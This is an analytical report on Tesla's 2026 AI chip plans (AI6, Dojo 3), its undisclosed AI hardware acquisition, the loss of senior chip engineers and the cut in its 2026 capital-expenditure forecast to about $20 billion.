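Tesla wants to use the AI6 in robotaxis, customers' cars, Optimus robots and perhaps data centres in space. The robots and Tesla's training clusters will get it before customers' cars do, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026).

Cars may need AI6 sooner than Tesla planned. In early December 2026, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had abandoned AI4.5, which was meant to be the next chip for cars. The chip had run into a memory bandwidth bottleneck, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). In April, Musk had promised only about 10% more bandwidth than AI4. Tesla's Chinese office did not respond when a reporter asked it to confirm the cancellation, according to 刘's *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (2026).

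That leaves the AI5 and AI6 as the known candidates for future cars. IT之家 reported that Tesla designed both mainly for robots and data centres, and is still working out what it would have to change for cars, which have stricter safety requirements. Cutting power use could be one of the harder changes. 快科技 reported that the AI5 is expected to draw 250 to 800 watts, depending on the use, whereas Tesla's engineers allowed 100 watts for the two chips in their first car computer.

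The AI6's expected date has moved back by two or three years. BASENOR's *Tesla's Chip Roadmap*, a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, gave tape-out in December 2026 and mass production in the second half of 2027. In June 2026 the AI6 was still going through engineering reviews, and IT之家 estimated production in the second half of 2028 by adding Musk's target of nine months between chips to the AI5's date. By November, 快科技 gave 2029 to 2030, though it didn't make clear whether the date came from Tesla.

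The latest date for the AI6, 2030, is the most believable. Tesla's first chip reached customers in 2019 and the AI4 in early 2023, and Musk expects volume production of the AI5 in mid-2027, so each generation has taken about four years. Even a 2030 release would be faster than that, and a release nine months after the AI5 would take about a fifth of the usual time.

### What "80 times" compares

In the roadmap, Tesla said the AI6 would have 80 times the compute of AI4 and nine times the memory. (Tesla's new SI labels for these chips stand for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", as IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026) explained.)

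Tesla didn't state the number format, which could change the result by a factor of two or three. A chip can do more operations a second on 4-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones because each multiplication needs less circuitry. Nvidia's Rubin processor, for instance, does 50,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits. If Tesla compared 4-bit operations on AI6 with 8-bit operations on AI4, part of the gain would come from using less precise numbers.

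Tesla also apparently didn't say whether it was comparing chips, boards or whole systems. The memory figure suggests single chips. Each AI4 chip has 16 GB, and nine times that is 144 GB, the amount HardverFokusz.hu reported for the AI6 in October, after Musk cut its memory by a third. But Tesla could have compared boards or whole systems for compute.

Tom's Hardware, as relayed by 快科技, estimated the AI6's absolute performance from the multiple. Musk once said that AI4 was three to eight times as powerful as Hardware 3, which Tesla rated at 72 trillion operations a second. Multiplying the resulting range for AI4 by 80 gives 17,280 to 46,080 trillion operations a second for the AI6.

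Even the low end is probably too high for raw compute. Tesla put the AI5 at 40 times the AI4, which Musk has explained as eight times the compute multiplied by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. He has also said the AI6 will be about twice as powerful as the AI5, so it would have about 16 times the AI4's raw compute, or 20 times if the AI5 has ten times the AI4's compute, the more recent figure.

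Unless the absolute figures for AI5 are badly wrong, they also show that the 80-fold gain from AI4 to AI6 must include something besides raw compute. If AI5 does 2,000–2,500 trillion operations a second, AI6 should do 4,000–5,000 trillion. That would be 80 times AI4's rate only if AI4 did 50–63 trillion, which is less than the chip Tesla introduced in 2019.

The AI6 would perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a third of the compute of Rubin, which Nvidia was already shipping in 2026. The gap may not matter in a robot, where a chip has to be cheap and run off a battery, but it matters more if Tesla wants to train networks on the AI6.

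In June, Musk also said the AI6 could set a record for usable compute per wafer, which is the compute of one chip multiplied by the number of working chips on a wafer. Maximising this makes sense when wafers are scarce, but Musk gave no numbers. The AI6 hasn't been made yet, so its yield, the share of chips that work, can't be measured.

### Why Tesla restarted Dojo

Tesla restarted Dojo in January 2026, five months after disbanding the team. The new training chip is called Dojo 3, or D3. Progress on the AI5 was probably a major reason for the restart. Musk had said the AI5's design was almost finished and the AI6's was at an early stage, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), so some of Tesla's chip engineers should have had time for another project. When Musk announced the AI5's tape-out in April, he named Dojo 3 and the AI6 as the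 chips to follow, according to Mujtaba's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures*.

That month Tesla told shareholders that it was continuing with Dojo 3 "in an effort to reduce the cost of training over time". The saving depends on how many chips Tesla needs and how good they are. Suppose that:

- Nvidia charges $40,000 for a processor.
- Tesla can make an equally fast one for $20,000.
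- The design and software cost Tesla $1 billion.

Tesla would break even at 50,000 processors. It already has training clusters rated at up to 230,000 H100 equivalents, so it could plausibly use that many. But if Nvidia's newest processor is twice as fast by the time Dojo 3 is ready, Tesla will need two of its own for each of Nvidia's and will save nothing on the hardware. Delays to Dojo 3 therefore weaken the financial case for it.

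Musk stopped Dojo in 2025 because he didn't want Tesla to divide its resources between two quite different chip designs. Tesla is now dividing them again. Finishing the AI5 made this easier for a while, but the AI6 will need the same engineers as it approaches tape-out.

### From on-chip memory to stacked memory

The new design drops the original Dojo's most distinctive feature, which was keeping its data in SRAM. This type of memory sits on the processor itself and stores each bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors. At the Hot Chips conference in 2022, Tesla engineer Emil Talpes said that the defining goal was scalability and that Tesla had relied on "very fast and very distributed SRAM storage throughout the mesh", according to Not Tesla App's *A look at Tesla's Dojo supercomputer shared at Hot Chips 34*.

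TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* identified the D1 chip's main weakness as the lack of an external memory interface of its own, although it could exchange data with neighbouring chips very fast. Competing processors have less memory on the chip but a fast connection to a large amount of memory beside it.

Tesla plans to follow its competitors by building Dojo 3 from several chiplets, small chips that work together in one package, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) close by. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the kind of memory in ordinary computers, with thousands of vertical connections running through it. DRAM needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it stores far more data in the same area than SRAM does.

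A network with 10 billion weights needs 10 GB of memory to run at one byte per weight. Training it typically takes around 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores a more precise copy of each weight, how much to adjust it and some running averages. The table compares a Dojo tile of 25 D1 chips, which ServerNews put at 11 GB of SRAM, with a processor that has eight HBM stacks of 36 GB each. Tesla hasn't announced Dojo 3's capacity, so the HBM processor is only an example of what HBM allows.

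| | Memory needed | Dojo tile, 11 GB | Processor with HBM, 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the network | 10 GB | Barely fits | Fits |
| Training the network | 160 GB | Needs 15 tiles | Fits |

Tesla could spread the network over 15 tiles, as it designed Dojo to do. But that would tie up 375 chips to get enough memory, whether or not Tesla needed that much computing power. Its programmers would also have to arrange the network so that most data travelled only between neighbouring chips.

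Tesla gives up speed, because a D1 chip can read its own memory several times faster than even the newest processors can read HBM, and with less delay. This doesn't slow training much, since a training chip can use each weight it fetches for many video clips. A robot or car has to fetch the weights again for its latest images, which probably explains why Tesla is moving towards SRAM with the AI6. It plans to pair nearly half of that chip's AI accelerators with SRAM to avoid waiting for the LPDDR6 main memory, according to IT之家.

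HBM is also much cheaper than SRAM for the same capacity. TSMC's 2 nm process fits about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimetre, so 288 GB would need about 60,000 square millimetres, or most of a wafer. At $30,000 a wafer, the SRAM alone would cost Tesla roughly $30,000. Eight stacks of HBM probably cost several thousand dollars, even at 2026's high memory prices.

HBM is hard to get. SRAM is made on the same wafer as the processor, but only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume, and Nvidia and the cloud companies buy most of it. Mounting the HBM stacks beside the processor also requires advanced packaging, which is scarce too. Samsung could in principle supply the chiplets, the memory and the packaging, but Tesla hasn't named a manufacturer for Dojo 3. The research fab in Austin is meant to handle all three, so it would be a natural place to develop such a chip.

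Chiplets waste less silicon than one large chip. If a 200-square-millimetre chiplet has an 80% chance of working, a single chip four times as large has a 41% chance (0.8⁴). By testing the chiplets and assembling only the good ones, Tesla could use about twice as much of each wafer. But moving data between chiplets takes more time and energy than moving it within one chip, and a fault in the packaging can ruin several good chiplets. Tesla also built the old tile from 25 separate chips, so this part of the design isn't entirely new.

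### Dojo 3 in space

BASENOR's *Tesla Dojo 3 Chip Discussions Begin* described Dojo 3 as a chip for computing in space, and Tom's Hardware's headline described it as "headed to space". This fits the plan for the Terafab to also supply SpaceX's orbital data centres, but the roadmap contains very little about computing in space. ServerNews translated one of Tesla's design goals for Dojo 3 as the floor space it occupies, then added that the chip would apparently be optimised for outer space. Both readings may come from a single use of the English word "space".

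Orbit is attractive because a satellite can be in sunlight nearly all the time and needs no land or grid connection. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a panel that converts a quarter of it produces about 340 watts per square metre. A cluster drawing one megawatt, enough for several hundred large AI processors, would need around 2,900 square metres of panels.

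Nearly all of that power turns into heat. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A flat radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so the one-megawatt cluster would need about 800 square metres. At 80 °C it would need about 630. These are minimums because the radiator also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth.

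Running the chips hotter would therefore save weight, but HBM makes this difficult. Its DRAM capacitors lose charge faster as they warm up, and heat does not easily escape from the lower chips in a stack. A design that works well in a data centre in Texas could need considerable changes for orbit.

Radiation also damages electronics over time, and a single particle can flip a stored bit. In a common number format, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. During training, that error could spread through the calculation and ruin the weights. Engineers can add error-correcting memory, save the weights regularly and choose circuits that tolerate more radiation, but all of these add expense or reduce performance. ServerNews inferred that at least some versions of Dojo 3 would have to resist radiation. Tesla gave no specifications for radiation, power or cooling.

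Training is poorly suited to orbit because it needs very fast links between large numbers of chips, and laser links between satellites carry far less data than the connections inside a data centre. Tesla would also have to send huge amounts of driving video to the satellites. Running trained networks would be a better fit, because each satellite could answer requests on its own.

The plan is also in tension with Tesla's stated aim of cheaper training. Every feature Tesla adds for orbit makes Dojo 3 more expensive on the ground, while the benefit would go mainly to SpaceX. Tesla could avoid this by making separate versions, but that would take more engineering.

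### The engineers who left

Tesla has been losing senior hardware staff while trying to design these chips. The most relevant departure in 2026 was Shishuang Sun, its senior director of AI hardware design, who joined the startup DensityAI in July. According to Electrek, Sun first worked at Tesla on the team behind its original self-driving computer, spent just over two years at Waymo, and returned in January 2021 to work on both Dojo and the car computers.

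Sun's work covered chip packaging, power delivery and cooling. Dojo 3 depends on all three, since Tesla has to mount chiplets and memory stacks close together, supply them with a large current and remove the heat. At DensityAI, Sun runs packaging and system hardware. DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) noted that Tesla had lost another senior hardware leader around the same time.

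Raj Jegannathan, the vice president who built and ran Tesla's training clusters, also left after 13 years. He began stepping back in February and announced his departure in June, according to IT之家's *任职13年后，特斯拉AI基础设施副总裁杰加纳坦正式离职* (2026). He didn't design chips, so his departure is more likely to affect how Tesla runs its Nvidia clusters than when the AI6 arrives. It could also affect Dojo 3 later, when Tesla has to make a new chip work in a large cluster.

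The departures are unlikely to affect the AI5 much. Tesla had finished its main design before Sun left, and Samsung's version taped out in the same month. The AI6 is more exposed because Tesla was still reviewing its design in June, although Tesla's plan to reuse the AI5's packaging approach should help. The departures can't explain all of the AI6's delay, because its expected date had already slipped by about a year before Sun left.

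Dojo 3 is the project most at risk, because Tesla is replacing the old memory system and packaging at the same time, and many of the people who learned from the first Dojo's mistakes now work for DensityAI. By September, DensityAI was in talks to raise money at a $10 billion valuation, The Information reported, which should make it easier to hire more of these people. A replacement for Sun might need several months to learn the job, and rebuilding a whole team would take longer. Tesla hasn't published a date for Dojo 3, so outsiders won't be able to tell if it is late.

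## Which company Tesla bought and where its technology could fit

Tesla has not publicly named the AI hardware company it bought or described its technology. Electrek reported the closing in July 2026, and no confirmed identification seems to have surfaced by early December. DensityAI, the startup that has been hiring Tesla's chip engineers, is very probably not the company, though most speculation has centred on it.

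Public records could still identify the startup. Buyers usually record patent transfers with the US patent office, in a database anyone can search. If Tesla took over the startup's stock-option plan, it would normally have to register the shares under that plan's name. Employees also update their online profiles, which is partly how Tesla's purchase of the software startup DeepScale became public in 2019. *Why Tesla Quietly Acquired DeepScale, a Machine Learning Startup That's 'Squeezing' A.I* (Reisinger, 2019) reports that DeepScale's chief executive, Forrest Iandola, wrote on LinkedIn that he had joined Tesla's Autopilot team. The published guesses about the 2026 purchase cite no evidence of this kind.

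### DensityAI

Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition* shows that Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, suggested DensityAI as the acquisition target in an April 28 post on X. In July, Electrek reported that "market speculation" had centred on DensityAI. Lambert wrote that article too, so the two mentions hardly count as separate evidence.

DensityAI was a reasonable guess in April. Its founders had worked on Dojo, and about 20 of their colleagues had followed them out of Tesla. Tesla restarted Dojo in January 2026 and needed people who knew how to build a training computer. Buying DensityAI would have brought many of them back at once. Tying most of the price to the engineers staying would have made sense, since they had already left once.

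Later reports have weakened the theory that Tesla bought DensityAI. Shishuang Sun left Tesla for DensityAI in July, after the purchase had closed. The move isn't decisive, because Electrek learned of it from Sun's LinkedIn profile, which would look much the same if Tesla secretly owned the startup. But in September, The Information reported that DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $10 billion valuation. According to Sina's *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026), that figure includes the new money. If DensityAI raised $500 million, for example, investors would value the existing company at $9.5 billion, almost five times what Tesla paid for its unnamed target.

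The fundraising is much harder to explain than the difference in price. Valuations of AI startups can multiply within months, but investors don't normally buy shares in a startup that another company has just bought outright. Even if the talks fail, DensityAI was still trying to sell its own shares in September.

The DensityAI theory could still be right in two ways, though there is evidence against both. Tesla could have kept DensityAI as a separate subsidiary that raises outside money, as Alphabet does with Waymo. But investors would care a great deal that Tesla owned it, and the reports on the talks describe DensityAI only as a company started by former Tesla staff. Or Tesla could have bought one patent from DensityAI, hired a few of its engineers and left the rest alone, but Tesla wrote that it had acquired "an AI hardware company".

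The patent also makes DensityAI an unlikely match. The US patent office typically takes about two years to grant a patent, or roughly a year on its fast track, and DensityAI was founded only in 2024 or 2025. Tesla would normally already own anything DensityAI's founders invented while they worked at Tesla. Overall, there is perhaps a one-in-twenty chance that Tesla bought DensityAI.

### Atomic Semi

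The only other named candidate is Atomic Semi, a startup that develops small chip factories. *Tesla Finalizes $1.95 Billion Acquisition of Mysterious AI Hardware Startup*, an anonymous summary in Daily News, attributes the idea to "industry speculation" and cites no source.

Atomic Semi has some links to Tesla's plans. Jim Keller, who helped lead Tesla's first chip team, co-founded the company. In July 2026 it renamed itself Fab2 and moved its headquarters to Austin (Chang, 2026, *Jim Keller startup Fab2 targets small-fab mass production*). Tesla is building its research fab in the same city, and Musk wants it to be close to a small factory that makes test chips quickly.

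But the company made these changes just after Tesla's purchase closed, and it made them as a business with plans of its own. *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (James, 2026) describes its intended role as a "fab fab", a factory that makes factories. A new subsidiary could also change its name and move to its owner's city, so the changes are weaker evidence against a purchase than DensityAI's fundraising is. The larger difficulty is that Tesla called its target an "AI hardware company", which would be a strange name for a maker of chip factories, since these could produce chips for any purpose.

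Atomic Semi is therefore possible but unlikely. Tesla most likely bought a company that nobody has publicly suggested.

### What the terms suggest

Tesla recorded only one asset from the purchase, a patent with its related technology. An established chip company would usually have many patents, along with products, customers and laboratory equipment. If the company Tesla bought had owned much of that, Tesla would have had to record more than one kind of asset.

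The company's name has stayed secret for more than seven months, which suggests that the team was small, because it is much easier to keep 20 people from updating their profiles than 200. The terms of the deal are weaker evidence, because accountants don't record employees as an asset and a company with 200 engineers could also have one important patent.

The size of the conditional payment suggests that Tesla wanted more than the engineers' time. Divided equally among 50 people, $1.73 billion would come to about $35 million each. Among 200, it would still be nearly $9 million each. A few famous AI researchers command that sort of money, but a whole team of hardware engineers normally doesn't. (The founders would probably get far more than an equal share.)

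Payments that depend on "successful deployment" are useful when buyer and seller disagree about whether a technology will work. Suppose the whole $1.73 billion depended on deployment, and the founders thought success 80% likely while Tesla thought it 20% likely. With the unconditional $0.22 billion included, the founders would expect to receive:

0.22 + 0.8 × 1.73 ≈ $1.6 billion

Tesla would expect to pay:

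0.22 + 0.2 × 1.73 ≈ $0.57 billion

So both sides could accept the same contract, even though no fixed price would have suited them both. If the product had been finished, Tesla could have tested it before signing, and the two sides would have had less to disagree about. The terms therefore suggest that the technology was still unproven, as does Tesla's judgement in the second quarter that the milestones were "improbable".

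Tesla doesn't seem to have paid out much of the conditional stock by the autumn. It reported having 3,953 million shares on October 15, about 7 million more than in mid-April after excluding Musk's exercised options and forfeited award. At the first-quarter rate, ordinary employee awards would add roughly 8 million shares in six months, enough to explain the whole increase without the 4 million or more shares that the acquired team could earn. This estimate is rough, but it fits with the fact that Tesla hasn't yet deployed the technology.

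The terms leave open what Tesla counts as deployment and whether the company already had a prototype.

### Five places the technology could go

The table lists five possible uses for the technology and where Tesla could first deploy each one. All of this is inferred from Tesla's needs, and Tesla has confirmed none of it.

| Use | What the purchase could add | First likely deployment |
|---|---|---|
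| Car and robot inference | Circuits that run networks faster or on less power | AI6, around 2029–2030 |
| Training | A processor design, or faster links between chips | Dojo 3, no date |
| Memory and packaging | Faster transfer of data between memory and processor | AI6 or Dojo 3 |
| Chip manufacture | New machines or methods for making chips | Research fab, once built |
| Data-centre systems | Better power supply, cooling or networking | Cortex 2, already starting up in April 2026 |

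Inference is the obvious use for the technology because Tesla hopes to put its chips in millions of robots, so a small saving on each chip would add up. If Tesla made 6.8 million chips a year for its cars and first Optimus line, the technology would have to save $57 a chip to earn back $1.95 billion in five years. With the second Optimus line at its full ten million robots a year, a saving of $15 a chip would be enough. But Tesla finished designing the AI5 in the month it agreed to the purchase, so the technology came too late for that chip. It could still go into the AI6, though adding an unproven circuit to a design already under review would risk further delay. Tesla has also designed inference chips for ten years, so it needs outside help less here than anywhere else.

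Tesla needs more help with training, because it has lost much of the original Dojo team. If it pays around $40,000 for each Nvidia processor, a cluster of 230,000 costs about $9.2 billion, so technology that cut the price of that cluster by a fifth would nearly pay for the deal. But one patent is only a small step towards a training chip. Tesla would also need software that splits a network over thousands of processors and keeps them busy, and Dojo 3 would still have to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling at the time of its release.

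Memory and packaging are a better match for a single patent, which could cover a new way to stack memory or connect it to a processor. Musk has called memory bandwidth the "choke point" for inference, and Tesla reportedly cancelled the AI4.5 because of it. An improvement could also serve both the AI6 and Dojo 3, which would help justify the price. However, Tesla's known plans use standard memory, LPDDR in the AI6 and HBM in Dojo 3. Tesla would have to persuade a memory maker to produce a new type or learn to make it itself, and either could take many years.

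(DensityAI may be working on the same problem. The Information filed its article on the company under "3D DRAM stacking", among other topics, and Daily News credited it with "novel memory architectures". If Tesla bought someone else, this says nothing about the target, but it does suggest that people who know Tesla's chips well see an opportunity in memory.)

The case for chip manufacture rests mostly on timing. Tesla, which has never made a chip, broke ground on the research fab in the same month as the agreement. *Musk assembles Intel, SpaceX talent for Tesla wafer fab ambitions* (Liang, 2026) reports that it was also gathering people from Intel and SpaceX for the work. But hiring experienced people is much cheaper than buying a company for $2 billion, and the phrase "AI hardware" fits no better here than it does for Atomic Semi. Tesla would also have had nowhere to deploy the technology.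 *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk's new ATCF chip fab* (Tyson, 2026) reports from aerial footage that crews were still doing groundwork at the site in August. That could explain why Tesla thought the milestones improbable, but there are many other possible explanations.

Data-centre systems would be the quickest to put to use, and Tesla already has a business there. It sells Megapack batteries to smooth the uneven power draw of AI training, and SpaceX bought $405 million of them in the first half of 2026, Electrek reported. Tesla has also floated "megapods", groups of its own chips installed at Supercharger stations to use their power connections for AI computing. Better cooling or power conversion would help with either. But if such equipment worked, Tesla could install it in Cortex 2 within months, so it would have had less reason to call deployment improbable. It could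 also buy the equipment from a supplier, as other data-centre owners do. A more ambitious technology, such as using light to carry data between chips, would fit the deal's terms better.

Memory and packaging seem the most likely fit for the acquired company's technology, at perhaps one chance in three, followed by training and inference. These odds are based almost entirely on what Tesla needs, because the only evidence about the company itself is two sentences in Tesla's filings.

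### Tesla's earlier technology purchases

In 2019 Tesla bought two companies for their technology, with quite different results. One of them, DeepScale, had raised $18.5 million and made software that helped a car recognise its surroundings with less computing power, according to Reisinger. Tesla didn't comment on the purchase and has never said how much of the software reached its cars. That may be normal when a small software company is bought, because its engineers join a larger team and within a few years outsiders can't tell which work is theirs.

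Maxwell Technologies is the more useful comparison, because Tesla bought it for an unproven manufacturing method. Maxwell made ultracapacitors, which store electricity for short bursts, but Tesla wanted Maxwell's process for coating battery electrodes with dry powder instead of a wet paste that has to be dried in long ovens. Tesla paid roughly $200 million in stock, about as much as the unconditional part of the 2026 deal, and sold the ultracapacitor business in 2021. The dry process worked in the laboratory but was very hard to scale up. Tesla did not report making both electrodes of its 4680 battery cells this way until January 2026, almost seven years after it announced the purchase.

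Tesla doesn't always keep the companies it buys. It bought Wiferion, a wireless charging startup, in 2023 and later sold it, according to *Tesla acquires AI hardware company amid AI, robotics efforts*. Tesla may have kept the parts it wanted, since it designed the Cybercab to charge wirelessly.

If the AI hardware takes as long as Maxwell's process did, Tesla will deploy it in about 2033. The engineers may have much less time to earn their stock, since awards to startup employees commonly run for about four years.

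## How the spending forecast fell back to $20 billion

Tesla paid for the AI hardware company in stock, so the purchase used none of the $25 billion it planned to spend in 2026. In October Tesla lowered that forecast to more than $20 billion. It gave no reason, but by then it was far behind schedule, partly because it was slow to pay its bills.

### The July forecast

Tesla's capital expenditures reached a quarterly record of $5.79 billion in the second quarter, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). On the July earnings call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja repeated the forecast of more than $25 billion and said spending would increase further in the second half of the year.

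The $25 billion forecast was already hard to reach. Tesla had spent $8.28 billion in the first six months, which left $16.7 billion for the other six, or about $8.4 billion a quarter. It would have had to beat its new quarterly record by 44% in both remaining quarters.

Tesla's shares fell 13%, which S&P Global put down to the quarter's weak earnings and low cash. Free cash flow was minus $1.09 billion. Tesla reported a profit of $1.1 billion, but De Lombaerde (2026) pointed out in *CFO* that most of it came from a $1 billion paper gain on its SpaceX shares.

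中财网's *特斯拉资本支出激增 多款重磅新品量产计划推迟* (2026) reported that Tesla no longer planned to mass-produce the Cybercab, the Semi truck or the Megapack 3 battery in 2026. This was probably an overstatement, since Tesla wrote in its July update that it had started making the Cybercab and that the other two "remain on schedule for production starting in 2026". At most, Tesla had stopped promising large volumes that year.

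### The October forecast

On October 21 Tesla wrote in its third-quarter 10-Q that it expected capital expenditures "to be in excess of $20 billion in 2026". It described the spending as "driven by our SI initiatives", using its new term for AI, and listed much the same purposes as in April, which don't explain why the forecast fell. According to Lambert, Tesla left the change out of the shareholder letter it published the same day. Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) noted that Tesla also didn't say what it would spend less on.

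Reuters put the new forecast at "roughly" $20 billion, a fifth less than the earlier $25 billion. Tesla stated its forecast as a minimum, so the cut could turn out smaller.

| 2026 | Capital expenditure, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.49 |
| Second quarter | 5.79 |
| Third quarter | 4.73 |
| Total to September | 13.01 |
| Fourth quarter, to reach $25 billion | 11.99 |
| Fourth quarter, to reach $20 billion | 6.99 |

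To reach $25 billion, Tesla would have needed to spend more than twice its quarterly spending record in the fourth quarter. Even the $7 billion needed to reach $20 billion would beat that record by 21%. If Tesla only matches its average for the second and third quarters, it will finish the year at about $18.3 billion and miss the new forecast.

More than half of the $5 billion cut therefore came from money Tesla had not spent by the end of September, before it announced the cut. At an even pace, the July forecast implied spending of $8.4 billion in the third quarter, and Tesla spent $3.6 billion less than that. Analysts expected a slower start, at $7.5 billion, and Tesla fell $2.8 billion short of that.

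Tesla's October forecast has the same wording as January's, "in excess of $20 billion", but the January figure left out solar manufacturing and the Terafab. Tesla has since ordered equipment for solar manufacturing and the research fab. If the October forecast includes those orders, Tesla now expects to spend less on everything else than it expected to in January, unless the final total is well above $20 billion.

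### Bills that Tesla hasn't paid yet

Tesla counts capital expenditure only when it pays. Lambert reported that Tesla had $3.67 billion of equipment and construction booked but not yet paid for at the end of September, up from $2.63 billion at the end of June.

To estimate how much Tesla actually added in the quarter, we can take the cash it paid and add the increase in unpaid bills:

4.73 + (3.67 − 2.63) = $5.77 billion

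(Adding the whole $3.67 billion would be a mistake, because $2.63 billion of bills were already outstanding when the quarter began.)

The same calculation for the second quarter gives a slightly lower number than the cash figure, because Tesla owed about $2.8 billion at the end of March.

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | 5.79 | 4.73 |
| Change in unpaid bills | About −0.2 | +1.04 |
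| Equipment and construction added | About 5.6 | 5.77 |

Tesla's payments fell by 18% between the two quarters, but the amount it bought and built rose slightly. It's more accurate to say that Tesla failed to speed up in the summer than that it started to slow down, which is what the cash figures alone would suggest.

Late payment can't explain the whole cut. Tesla missed analysts' expectations for the quarter by $2.8 billion, and late payment accounts for about $1.0 billion of that. For late payment to explain the full $5 billion cut, Tesla's unpaid bills would have to rise from $2.6 billion in June to about $7.6 billion in December.

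### Where the surprise cash came from

Tesla reported free cash flow of $1.53 billion for the third quarter. Analysts had expected it to burn $4.92 billion, according to KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*, a Reuters report. Taneja had told investors in April to expect negative free cash flow for the rest of the year.

Tesla beat the cash flow forecast by $6.45 billion. Lower capital expenditure accounts for $2.8 billion of that, and the other $3.7 billion came from operations, which brought in $6.26 billion. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Reuters that the cash came "from spending billions less than planned" and not from stronger profits. He is right about profits, but lower spending explains less than half of the difference.

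A fall in working capital supplied $2.59 billion of the cash from operations. Working capital is the money a company has tied up in unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills, minus what it owes its suppliers, so reducing it brings in cash without adding to profit. Tesla delivered 486,532 vehicles in the quarter but built only 464,391, so it sold about 22,000 from stock. At roughly $35,000 each, Tesla's average cost per vehicle in the second quarter, that would release about $0.8 billion. The rest probably includes bills from parts suppliers that Tesla will have to pay later.

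Tesla can't keep selling from stock for long. Its inventory fell from 15 days of sales to 11, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. The lowest level in the previous five quarters was 10 days.

Without the help from working capital and late payment for equipment, free cash flow would have been clearly negative:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Reported free cash flow | 1.53 |
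| Cash released from working capital | −2.59 |
| Increase in unpaid equipment and construction bills | −1.04 |
| Free cash flow without either | −2.10 |

Tesla ended September with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, but much of the reported cash came in early, which leaves less for later quarters.

Even so, Tesla will probably use much less of its savings in 2026 than the roughly $10 billion that the April plan implied. Free cash flow for the first nine months was $1.9 billion. If Tesla spends $7 billion in the fourth quarter and its operations bring in about $5 billion, their quarterly average so far this year, free cash flow for 2026 will be close to zero. Unwinding some of the working capital would make it negative.

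### Why operating income fell

Tesla's operating income fell 56% from a year earlier, to $718 million, on almost unchanged revenue of $28.05 billion. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, linked the fall to higher spending on AI and Optimus. The accounts support this:

| Billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 5.05 | 5.49 | +0.44 |
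| Research and development | 1.63 | 2.76 | +1.13 |
| Other operating expenses | 1.80 | 2.02 | +0.22 |
| Operating income | 1.62 | 0.72 | −0.91 |

Tesla's existing business did better than the year before, even though its income from regulatory credits fell 73%, to $113 million. The rise in research and development alone was larger than the entire fall in operating income. (The comparison is slightly kind to 2026, because the 2025 quarter included the $238 million charge for shutting down Dojo. Without that charge, the fall would have been 61%.)

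In July Taneja said research spending was rising partly because Tesla was preparing to produce the Semi, Optimus and the Cybercab. These costs are separate from capital expenditure, so Tesla spent much more on developing its new products in the same quarter that it fell behind on buying equipment to make them.

### Slow projects, retreat or a merger

Slower projects are the most likely main cause of the cut. On the October call, Musk said Optimus still had problems with its supply chain, training data and hand design, according to IT之家's *路透社：特斯拉AI转型承压，2026全年支出目标降幅约20%* (2026). He expected solving them might take until the end of 2027, with deliveries to customers about a year later. In April he had expected the second Optimus line to start production around the summer of 2027. Buying machines for that line makes little sense while engineers may still redesign the hand.

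J.P. Morgan's analysts also wrote that the cut implied "delays in investments that matter for fruition of long-term opportunities", though it would help Tesla's cash in the short run, according to Reuters' *Tesla drops as spending pullback clouds AI, robotics ambitions* (2026).

Some projects were on time. Tesla began using Cybercabs in its robotaxi service in September and started making the Semi on its high-volume line in Nevada. The factories that build these vehicles need less new equipment once they are running. Tesla had also more than doubled its computing capacity in Texas, measured by power, in the first half of the year. If it paid for many of the added processors in the second quarter, that would help explain why spending peaked then.

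Late deliveries by equipment makers could have had the same effect as slow projects. They wouldn't show up in the unpaid bills, because Tesla generally records a machine only once it has received it. Chipmaking equipment often takes a year or more to arrive, and Tesla was still placing orders for the research fab in July. But Tesla hasn't blamed its equipment suppliers, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a machine was delivered late or ordered late.

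There is little evidence that Tesla was deliberately retreating from AI, although Ryan Lee of Direxion, which sells funds tied to Tesla's shares, told Reuters that the lower spending suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach to the AI arms race". Tesla had plenty of cash, and it raised research spending by 69%, which a company trying to save money would be unlikely to do. On the October call, Musk still named robotaxis, Optimus and the Terafab as the main sources of growth in the medium and long term, according to 财联社's *特斯拉财报会* (2026). His statement is weaker evidence than the research spending, because he would be unlikely to announce a retreat from any of them.

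The possible merger with SpaceX gives Tesla another motive to hold on to cash. The day before the results, Musk called a merger a "good idea" and said both companies had formed special committees to discuss it. Reuters suggested the extra cash could strengthen Tesla's position in a deal.

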